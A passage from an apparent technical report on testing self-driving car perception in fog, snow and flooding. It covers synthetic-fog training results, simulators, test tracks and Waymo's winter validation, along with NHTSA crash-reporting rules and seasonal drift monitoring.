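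Chaar and Weidl (2026) added four densities of fog to Waymo recordings in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*. They used 8,100 images for training and 4,800 for testing. They trained one YOLOv12 detector on the clear images and one on each fog density, and tested every detector in every condition. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for objects within 100 m, with their β values converted into visibility.

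| Trained on | Clear | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0.424 | 0.338 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| 100 m visibility | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| 50 m visibility | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.358 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| 33 m visibility | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.324 | 0.295 |
| 25 m visibility | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.265 |

In the thickest fog, the detector trained on clear images found 7.6% of objects, the one trained on the thinnest fog found 22.5%, and the one trained on the thickest fog found 23.2%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from training on any fog at all. Averaged over the five conditions, the detector trained on the thinnest fog scored 0.348, against 0.354 for a set of five detectors, each handling its own density. Chaar and Weidl's results give little support to their suggestion that a car should carry several specialised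 models.

The detector trained on the thickest fog did worse in that fog than the three trained on thinner fog, probably because of its labels. At a visibility of 25 m, an object 60 m away keeps less than 0.1% of its contrast, which is under one step on a 256-step scale, but it still has a box from the clear recording. Training on such images teaches a detector to draw boxes where no object is visible. Gohari and colleagues' hand-labelled images have the opposite fault.

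The same formula generated both the training and the test fog, so these gains may partly reflect learning to undo that formula. Mohamed and Huang tested whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog by training detectors on up to 270,000 Waymo images with synthetic fog, then fine-tuning them on real foggy images. At the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, these detectors did worse in real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. At ten times that rate, they did better, by at most 0.0117 mAP.

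That gain is small for 270,000 extra images, and it was the best result from any setting tested. It appeared only when fine-tuning could move the detector further from what it had learned in synthetic fog. Some of the gain may come from the additional street scenes rather than the fog. Synthetic fog seems useful here as a supplement to real foggy images, but the experiment gives no reason to think it can replace them.

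The density of the synthetic fog also matters. Two quite different detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOX-S, did about as well when trained on a mix of densities with 75% of the images as when trained on one density with all of them. This reduces the number of synthetic images needed, but those are easy to make, and real foggy images are still scarce.

### Rain and snow

Rain and snow are harder to add than fog because they change surfaces as well as the air. Streaks and flakes are easy to draw over an image, but a convincing wet street also needs reflections, gaps in the lidar data, and a plume of spray behind each car that grows with its speed. Snow cover needs buried kerbs, hidden lane paint, and drivers who follow the tyre tracks instead of the painted lanes.

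Generative networks instead learn from recordings how each kind of weather looks, then repaint a clear street to match. Mohamed and Huang mention one that covers seven conditions. Such a network can move or erase a pedestrian, which makes the original bounding box wrong. It also has few recordings of the worst weather to learn from, because filters like ZYT's discard the most degraded clips.

### Fully simulated scenes

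A simulator creates the street, traffic and sensor readings from scratch, so a developer can repeat a scene and change only the weather. For FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues generated 666 20-second scenes in CARLA, an open driving simulator, half by day and half by night. Each scene has four versions, one clear and three with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, and every vehicle is in the same place in all four.

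FogDrive's versions of a scene differ only in the simulated fog, so any difference in score between them comes from the fog. Real recordings can't offer that comparison, because the streets, cameras or traffic usually change along with the weather.

Panwar and colleagues found that training on several fog densities worked better than training on one, as in Clear2Fog, without additional images. Training detectors on foggy images also worked better than cleaning the images first with a dehazing program. Standard dehazing scores, which measure how closely the cleaned image matches the clear original, poorly predicted whether detection improved. A preference for realistic-looking images, as in the Clear2Fog comparisons, may predict just as poorly how much those images help a detector.

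Adding radar also improved detection at every fog density, but the design made this likely because the simulated fog did not alter the radar data. That is physically sound, but the result does not show how radar performs when wet snow blocks it.

FogDrive has no pedestrians, bicycles or motorcycles. The simulator's own traffic program drives every vehicle, and 21% of the front-camera frames contain no vehicles. Because the scenes are kept identical, nobody slows down in the fog. A developer could program slower and more hesitant drivers, but making them realistic would require recordings of how people drive in fog or snow, which are missing.

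Panwar and colleagues call fog with a visibility of 100 m moderate, while Chaar and Weidl call it light, so results can be compared only by visibility, not by these labels.

### Fog chambers and test tracks

Staged weather puts real water, ice or snow in front of real sensors. Bijelic and colleagues took repeatable measurements of lidar's range in a fog chamber, which they could not have done as cleanly by driving through natural fog.

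A chamber's length limits what it can test. Mohamed and Huang point out that one widely used lidar fog model was designed to reproduce measurements from a 30 m chamber. To imitate an object 60 m away in fog with β = 0.03, engineers can put it at 30 m in fog twice as thick. β times distance is the same in both cases, so the camera still keeps 17% of the contrast and the lidar 3% of its clear-air echo. But at half the distance the object looks twice as wide and high, and its clear-air echo is four times as strong, so a detector that passes at 30 m may still fail at 60 m. A half-size dummy corrects the apparent size for the camera, and a surface that reflects a quarter as much light corrects the echo strength for the lidar.

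A test track has room for a moving car, and engineers know exactly what is on it. They could flood a lane to 5 cm and then to 50 cm, and count how often the car drives into the water at each depth. Such a test is directly relevant to the San Antonio failure. Engineers can also use chambers and tracks to test whether heaters and wipers keep a sensor clear, which image-based simulation mostly leaves out. Neither provides ordinary traffic or the salt and slush that collect on a car over a winter.

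Driving to snowy places provides all of those, but researchers have to take whatever weather is there. Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real fog and snow, has about 13,000 frames from 10,000 km of driving, according to Panwar and colleagues.

### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo combines all of these methods. In October 2025, it described four steps: studying winter conditions, designing a system that works across them, validating it, and expanding service with rules about when the cars will operate.

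For the first step it drove in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and reported tens of thousands of miles in snow. One site was Truckee, California, which averages more than 200 inches of snow a winter, several times Denver's total (Colorado Sun, 2025). The sixth-generation cars have equipment to heat and clean their sensors, and software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. When a car detects less grip, it slows down and can pass the information to the rest of the fleet in that city.

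Validation consists of road driving, closed courses and simulation. On closed courses, Waymo makes its cars lose traction on ice. It has also put a car in a snow chamber and simulated a snow-covered Bourbon Street in New Orleans, after a snowfall there that it called a once-in-100-years event. Simulation is the only practical way to rehearse an event that rare. But its value depends on how closely the simulated snow predicts what the cars do in real snow, and Waymo gave no figures on that.

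Waymo was still validating its system in snow and ice, according to its November announcement for Minneapolis (*From the road*, 2025). In a February post about Boston, it described tests in "some of the snowiest cities in the country" (*From the road*, 2026). Neither post gave a new mileage figure.

Metzger reported in March 2026 that a dozen Waymo cars had spent five months mapping Denver with employees in the driver's seat, and had encountered hardly any snow. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, replied that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, and pointed to heavy snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that season. This is a good argument for recognising a snow-covered car, which looks much the same in Detroit as in Denver, but a weaker one for hazards that depend on local weather and road maintenance. In Denver, for example, melted snow refreezes at night and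 leaves the roads slick (Denver Gazette, 2025).

### What outside observers doubt

Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that self-driving cars struggle with uneven ploughing and partly covered roads, where people use faint cues such as the edge of a kerb. She called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Waymo's grip detection only partly solves this problem, because a car has to reach the ice to detect it before it can warn the cars that follow.

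Some winter problems have little to do with perception. Karp listed three that Waymo was still working on: finding pick-up points around snowbanks, charging in freezing temperatures, and adapting to road maintenance and closures. Simulated images would not reveal the charging problem.

May Mobility runs vans in Eden Prairie, a suburb of Minneapolis, with a person ready to take over. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026), people drove the vans throughout a snowstorm on 9 December 2025. People also drive them whenever the temperature is below 0 °F (−18 °C), because the manufacturer has not rated the sensors for such cold. This shows the demands of winter but does not predict how Waymo will do, because Waymo's cars have different sensors and have driven much more. Jeremy Bos of Michigan Technological University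 told the newspaper that automated cars are often safer drivers than people but do not adapt to new situations. If he is right, the winter hazards most likely to cause trouble are those nobody thought to simulate or stage.

### Driverless service in snow by December 2026

Waymo announced on 8 July 2026 that it would soon begin driverless rides in Denver, at first only for employees (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). By late August the new vans had carried employees for more than a month (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). The first selected members of the public could ride from 1 September (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). On 14 October Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but not Denver, to anyone with the app.

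Waymo's winter tests in Denver had people in the driver's seat, and its driverless rides there began in summer. TNW reported when the service opened that Waymo had not said whether the cars would drive in snow. By early December 2026, no public report showed Waymo carrying riders without a driver in snow, in Denver or anywhere else, though a ride through light flurries could have gone unnoticed. Waymo has paused service in the Bay Area because of a forecast, so it may not offer driverless rides during Denver's first big storm either.

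Waymo's safety record is almost no evidence about driving in a Denver winter. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) cites 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. A later Waymo update puts the figure at 95% and covers 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The record is strong evidence about driving in those cities, but they get almost no snow.

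### What each substitute can support in a safety argument

A failure in simulated weather is usually stronger evidence than a pass. Most substitutes leave out some of the difficulties of real weather, so a car that fails in synthetic fog will probably fail in real fog of the same thickness. The exception is a failure caused by the simulation itself, for example when a test penalises a detector for missing objects that the fog has completely hidden. Engineers have to rule out such causes before they treat the failure as real.

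| Substitute | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Fog added to clear recordings | One detector copes better than another as uniform daytime fog thickens | The detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians in real fog |
| Simulated scenes | Fog, and not a change in traffic, lowered the score | Failures will occur at a given rate in real storms |
| Fog or snow chamber | A lidar reaches a given distance, or a heater keeps a lens clear, in measured conditions | The same sensor works after a day of salt and slush |
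| Test track | The car stops before water of a known depth | The car copes with other drivers on a flooded street |
| Trips with a safety driver | The error rate in the storms and places visited | The error rate in another city, or with nobody to take over |

Only real storms can establish a failure rate in service, but a good simulator can make each of them worth more. Suppose a developer has results from n real storms, simulates those same storms, and also simulates thousands of others that represent the mix the fleet will meet. The real storms show how far the simulator is off, and the developer corrects the simulated average accordingly. With the best weighting, the estimate is as precise as one from

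n / (1 − r²)

real storms, where r is the correlation between real and simulated error rates across the n storms. With 25 storms and r = 0.9, the result is worth about 132 storms. With r = 0.5 it is worth 33, hardly more than the developer started with. A simulator without spray or iced-over lenses will have a low r if those cause many of the failures, and the developer can discover that only by going out in the storms.

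## How operators learn of seasonal failures after deployment

Some seasonal failures get past both validation and simulation and appear only in service. Six main channels bring them to light.

| Channel | Who sees the failure first | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs and requests for remote help | The operator | Seconds to days | Errors that the software did not flag |
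| Mandatory crash reports | The company, then the regulator | Days to weeks after the company hears of the crash | Failures that cause no crash |
| Complaints | The company or the regulator | Days to months | Failures that users cannot trace to the system |
| City officials and bystanders' videos | The public | Minutes to hours | Empty streets, and cars that look like any other |
| Reference data, such as official crop maps | The map-maker | Months | Errors that the reference data share |
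| Accident investigation | The investigators | One to three years for a full report | Failures that did no serious harm |

Operators learn of failures fastest from vehicle logs. A robotaxi company, for example, can use them to count how many requests for remote assistance its cars send in each hour of a storm. But a car that misclassifies deep water as a wet road sends no request, and its log may look normal until the motor stalls.

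According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, many driver-assistance systems in private cars record little about a crash, and the maker may never hear of one unless the owner gets in touch. A maker whose cars transmit detailed data can therefore report more crashes than its rivals even if its cars are no less safe.

Users complain only if they suspect the system. A driver who hits a stopped car in low sun may blame the sun instead, which may be why none of the nine Tesla crashes reached NHTSA through a driver's complaint. Bystanders can report a failure only if they recognise the system. A robotaxi has visible sensors and usually a company's name, so a witness on a flooded street can recognise and film it, but a Tesla that is steering itself looks like any other Tesla.

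### What American companies must report

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes under a Standing General Order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash had one of the results below. Here, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, and an automated system does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

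| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report | 15th of the next month |
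| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report | – |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice includes news reports and unverified claims, so a bystander's video can oblige a company to file once the media report on it. A company that learns of a crash months later may file months later. Tesla reported its fatal crash of November 2023 in June 2024, and NHTSA's summary does not include the date Tesla first learned of it.

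The 2025 amendment dropped a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and added the $1,000 threshold. It also ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had no crashes.

In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years and received 14 comments, many asking for changes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, left the order unchanged and declined to add mileage, near misses or more detailed classes of operating domain. The agency called the order an "early-warning mechanism" that is not currently meant for comparing technologies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation, which may reopen these questions. A month later it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme in which companies would have reported to it regularly, according to Crowell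 & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA's argument holds for the Tesla case, where four crash reports were enough to open an investigation. But the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) argued in a draft comment that clusters of minor failures under particular conditions can be early signs of a defect. This is especially true of seasonal faults. If a fault causes 30 minor crashes for every serious one, the first snowfalls will produce a cluster of minor crashes well before anyone is badly hurt. The order covers many of these crashes for robotaxis and none for driver assistance.

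The order defines a crash as an impact with another road user or with property, so operators probably don't have to report a robotaxi that stalls in floodwater or blocks a lane, as several did in San Francisco. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, revised for the state's December 2025 regulations, covers failures that leave a system unable to drive, whether or not a crash follows. It has fields for the date, time, coordinates and causes of each failure, and weather is one of nine causes. The template doesn't separate fog from snow, but an official can look that up from the time and place.

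### Whether crash reports can give a failure rate for each kind of weather

The federal incident report form has boxes for weather, lighting and road surface. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data from before the June 2025 amendment, lists the weather options as clear, snow, cloudy, fog or smoke, rain, severe wind, unknown and other. Glare, dust and flooding have no box. A company can describe them under "other", but a crash in low sun on a cloudless day also fits "clear". The main choices for road surface are dry, wet, and snow, slush or ice, so a road under 5 cm of water and one under 50 cm both count as wet. California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* has similar boxes.

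First reports can lack even the weather and road surface. A company may learn within minutes that an airbag has inflated but not whether the road was icy. The order requires the company to update certain fields when it learns more, including the free-text narrative but not weather or road surface.

Even complete weather boxes would supply only half of a failure rate, because companies don't have to report their mileage. Let c be snow's share of a company's crashes and p its share of the miles. The crash rate in snow, as a multiple of the rate in other weather, is

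[c / (1 − c)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose that 40 of a company's 800 reported crashes, or 5%, happened in snow.

| Snow's share of miles | Crash rate in snow, relative to other weather |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 times |
| 2% | 2.6 times |
| 5% | the same |
| 10% | 0.5 times |

Forty crashes in snow could mean that a system is five times as dangerous in snow or half as dangerous, depending on how many miles the fleet drove in it. Operators can't reliably estimate those miles from climate records, because a fleet that pauses for storms drives fewer snow miles than the local climate suggests. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crash counts without exposure data mix a system's behaviour with how much and where it drives.

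Waymo publishes enough mileage to estimate rough crash rates by city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) matches 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 with about 116 million miles, interpolated from Waymo's published milestones. Dividing crashes by miles gives 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The Austin figure is probably too high, because the calculation allocates miles by each city's share of all the miles Waymo has ever driven, and Austin, where service started later, must have a larger share of recent miles. The rates also don't separate dry days from storms.

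The monthly mileage that NHTSA has requested from Tesla is not split by location either, so January miles driven in Florida and Minnesota would be counted together.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that needs no mileage data. It assumes that the number of times other drivers run into the back of a fleet's cars is proportional to how much the fleet drives. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind. The ratio for human drivers is 1.

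The method might apply to weather as follows. In dry conditions, a fleet's cars hit the vehicle ahead 12 times, and other drivers hit them from behind 100 times, a ratio of 0.12. In snow the counts are 6 and 10, a ratio of 0.6, so snow appears to make the fleet five times as likely to cause such a crash. But people also skid into the cars ahead of them more often in snow. If they do so three times as often per mile, the fleet drove only a third as many snow miles as those 10 hits suggest, and the true increase is 15-fold.

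The 2025 amendment made the method harder to use for minor crashes. Companies no longer report crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs and did little damage, and the method uses those crashes as a proxy for mileage.

Narratives could in principle fill the gaps in the weather boxes. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the form. The model classified the lighting correctly in 86% of the crashes where a comparison was possible, which is good enough for a rough count. But companies write the narratives and leave things out. In at least 20 of 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the narrative did not mention it, so narratives may well omit details like the position of the sun too.

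Outsiders see even less, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative in a crash report, the software version and whether the vehicle was within its operating domain. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn from such redacted records. The public files also give only the month of each crash, so outsiders cannot look up that day's weather from the files alone.

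Reporting mileage by weather would solve most of this problem. NHTSA objects to the reporting burden, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year under the present order. If each of the 67 companies it expects to report automated-driving crashes spent two hours a month on a table of miles by weather, the total would rise by about 8%. The first table would take far longer, since a company would have to match its driving logs with weather records. That is still little extra work for companies that need the same figures for their own validation.

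### Satellite maps and aircraft

Operators can eventually check nearly every pixel of a US crop map against the Cropland Data Layer, the official map that the US Department of Agriculture publishes early in the year after the harvest. Someone who released a map in March with the accuracy of the off-season map of Kearney (36%) could learn of the failure about ten or eleven months later, after grain buyers had relied on it for a season. The comparison would cover the whole scene, including places that had drawn no complaints. However, the official map is itself made largely from satellite images, so if cloud or unusual weather causes the same errors in both maps, the comparison will not reveal them.

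Operators could avoid much of that wait by checking 50 randomly chosen fields from the road in June. The 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an accuracy of 36% from the 84% that the model reached with in-season images.

Aviation has two channels that road vehicles mostly lack, and the first is voluntary reporting. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send it accounts of incidents that ended safely. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The record can therefore include a crew's escape from severe icing, while a robotaxi's near miss in sleet stays in the company's logs. Voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

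The second is an independent investigator such as the NTSB, which is separate from the FAA and could criticise it over Roselawn. The NTSB also investigates road crashes, but only selected ones. Such investigations are thorough but slow. The NTSB issued urgent safety recommendations about a week after Roselawn, but its full report took almost two years, and the BEA's final report on Air France 447 took three.

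Incident reports help only if someone acts on them before the weather returns. The Roselawn and Air France 447 crashes both followed earlier warnings, so collecting reports is probably easier than acting on them.

### Why ordinary drift alarms handle seasons badly

Operators can use drift monitoring to look for failures without waiting for outside reports. Unlike live alarms, which track conditions from moment to moment, it compares a batch of recent data, such as a week's or a month's, with data from an earlier period and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

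The health-data software by Fernández-Narro and colleagues measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

d = √(½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the shares of each kind of data in the two periods. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log₂(p / m), a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 if the periods match and 1 if they share no kinds of data.

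Suppose snow appeared in 18% of a fleet's images last December, none this November and 20% this December. The Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) is 0.33 between November and this December, but only 0.02 between the two Decembers. An alarm that compares each month with the one before and fires at 0.1 will go off every December and again when the snow melts, so staff will soon ignore it.

The remedy is to compare each month with the same month in earlier years. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software plots each month as a point, with similar months close together. Seasonal data tend to trace a loop, and an ordinary December lands near previous Decembers. For images, another model must first convert each one into a fixed-length list of numbers. The software then reduces the list to at most three dimensions so that people can read the plots, but this reduction can hide a subtle change.

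Even when the images from two Decembers are similar, the model may handle the second set worse, for example because an update broke it. The software's tests across periods can't detect this, because they use new decision-tree models instead of the operator's model. To detect such failures, the operator has to label a sample of images each month and score the deployed model on them.

Yearly average accuracy is a poor way to detect seasonal failures. If accuracy is 85% in every quarter of one year and falls to 78% only in the next winter quarter, the yearly average drops by just 1.75 points, to 83.25%. An alarm that ignores changes of less than two points would miss this, but a comparison with the previous winter would show the full seven-point loss.

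But winters differ anyway, and an operator has few of them to compare. If accuracy in n past winters has a standard deviation of s, a new winter is suspiciously bad when it falls below their average by more than

t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when n is small. The table assumes s = 1.5 points and a false alarm rate of one winter in 20.

| Past winters | Drop needed to raise the alarm |
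|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6 points |
| 3 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points |

The seven-point loss would not trigger the alarm if the operator had only two past winters for comparison. Few robotaxi services have operated in a snowy city for more than two winters, and their sensors and software usually change between winters.

An operator with only one winter of data can still check whether an update made the model worse by running last winter's model and the new one on the same sample of this winter's images. A hard winter affects both scores, so if the new model scores 78% and the old one 85%, the update caused the difference.

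### A fault that waits for winter

These checks can reveal a seasonal failure only once the season arrives. If a developer releases an update on 1 April, after the last snow, and the update makes its robotaxis miss more obstacles in snow, the checks can't reveal the problem until it snows again.

| Date | Event | Time since the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | The update goes out | 0 |
| 1 December | First snow | 8 months |
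| 20 December | A robotaxi clips a parked car in snow | 8½ months |
| 15 January | Deadline for the company's report to NHTSA | 9½ months |
| Mid-February | The crash appears in NHTSA's public data | 10½ months |
| Mid-March | The developer releases a repair as the snow ends | 11½ months |
| 1 December | First snow in which the repair can show whether it works | 20 months |

If an update introduces a fault that appears only in snow, and the first snow falls eight months later, the fleet's good results in the meantime look like evidence that the update is safe. If the developer releases a version on the first of every month, nine versions have gone out by the first snow, and any of them could have caused the fault.

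How long operators wait to see a seasonal fault depends on when they release the update. In a city with snow from December to March, an update released on a random day runs for 2.7 months on average before it is used in a snowy month. A fault that causes failures only in a ten-year flood stays hidden for ten years on average.

### Replaying last winter

A developer can avoid waiting for winter by storing recordings from past winters and running every new version on them before release. This is the same comparison of old and new models, done in April instead of December. The developer counts the objects that only one of the two versions detects. Suppose the stored snow recordings contain 2,000 labelled pedestrians and the current version finds 1,700 of them, or 85%. The new version misses 200 of those 1,700 and finds 60 others, for a total of 1,560, or 78%. If the versions were equally good,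 the 260 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split of 200 to 60 is far too lopsided to be chance. The developer should also check that the losses come from more than one storm.

After a failure, recordings also help developers find the version that introduced the fault. With nine suspect versions, a developer replays the recording on the middle one first, which rules out about half of them, and repeats this with the rest until one remains, which takes at most four replays.

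As in validation, replay is a fair test only if the developer keeps the test storms out of training. The archive may come from older sensors, and it may lack severe storms because the service paused during them.

A recording also can't react to the new version, so if that version brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Replay can therefore test whether a system detects a flooded road, but testing whether it then stops requires a simulator or a track. In San Antonio the car detected the water, so it would probably have passed a replay test of its perception alone.

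In software engineering, a regression is the loss of something that used to work. According to NHTSA, Tesla often uses the word in internal documents about the performance of its software for detecting degraded cameras. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla to define the word and to supply any comparisons of performance between versions. It also asked for tests in reduced visibility from before and after Tesla's 2021 move to cameras alone. If Tesla tested each version on recordings of fog and glare, its answers should show that.

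Besides testing every release, an operator should repeat the test shortly before each season with the exact software and sensors then in service. That might mean testing in September for snow in Denver, and in February and August for low sun in Detroit. Repeating the test catches faults from outside the model, such as those caused by a new camera or a changed setting, and leaves a few weeks to repair them.

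### Sharing incidents and recording the weather

A single operator encounters few storms, so operators would find faults sooner if they shared their incident reports. Suppose a certain kind of ice storm reaches any one city in a quarter of winters. An operator in one city has a 75% chance of not encountering it in a given winter, but the chance that five operators in distant cities with independent weather all miss it is 24%.

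Companies have reasons not to share incident reports, which can end up in a lawsuit or help a rival. Sensors also differ, so a failure in one company's cars doesn't show that another's would fail, but a description of the scene is still useful. If one company reports that meltwater had refrozen under fresh snow at a junction, another can look for similar recordings in its own archive or stage the scene on a track. NASA's system is a possible model because it separates the description of an incident from the identity of whoever reported it. Companies can already learn about some incidents from the public crash files, but these leave out near misses and often the narrative.

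The easiest improvement is for operators to record the weather with every event, including remote help requests, hard braking and sudden disengagements as well as crashes. They should record measurements, such as visibility in metres, the sun's position and the state of the lens, instead of labels like "fog". Most of these values are already available from the car's sensors, its clock or the nearest weather station.

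The operator also needs to record the same values during ordinary driving, for example once a minute. Otherwise it can't calculate a failure rate, just as NHTSA can't for its 40 crashes in snow, because it doesn't know how many miles were driven in those conditions. With these records, the operator can compute the rate of help requests for each visibility band within days of the first fog and compare it with the rate for the same band a year earlier. This would let it distinguish a fault from a foggier autumn.
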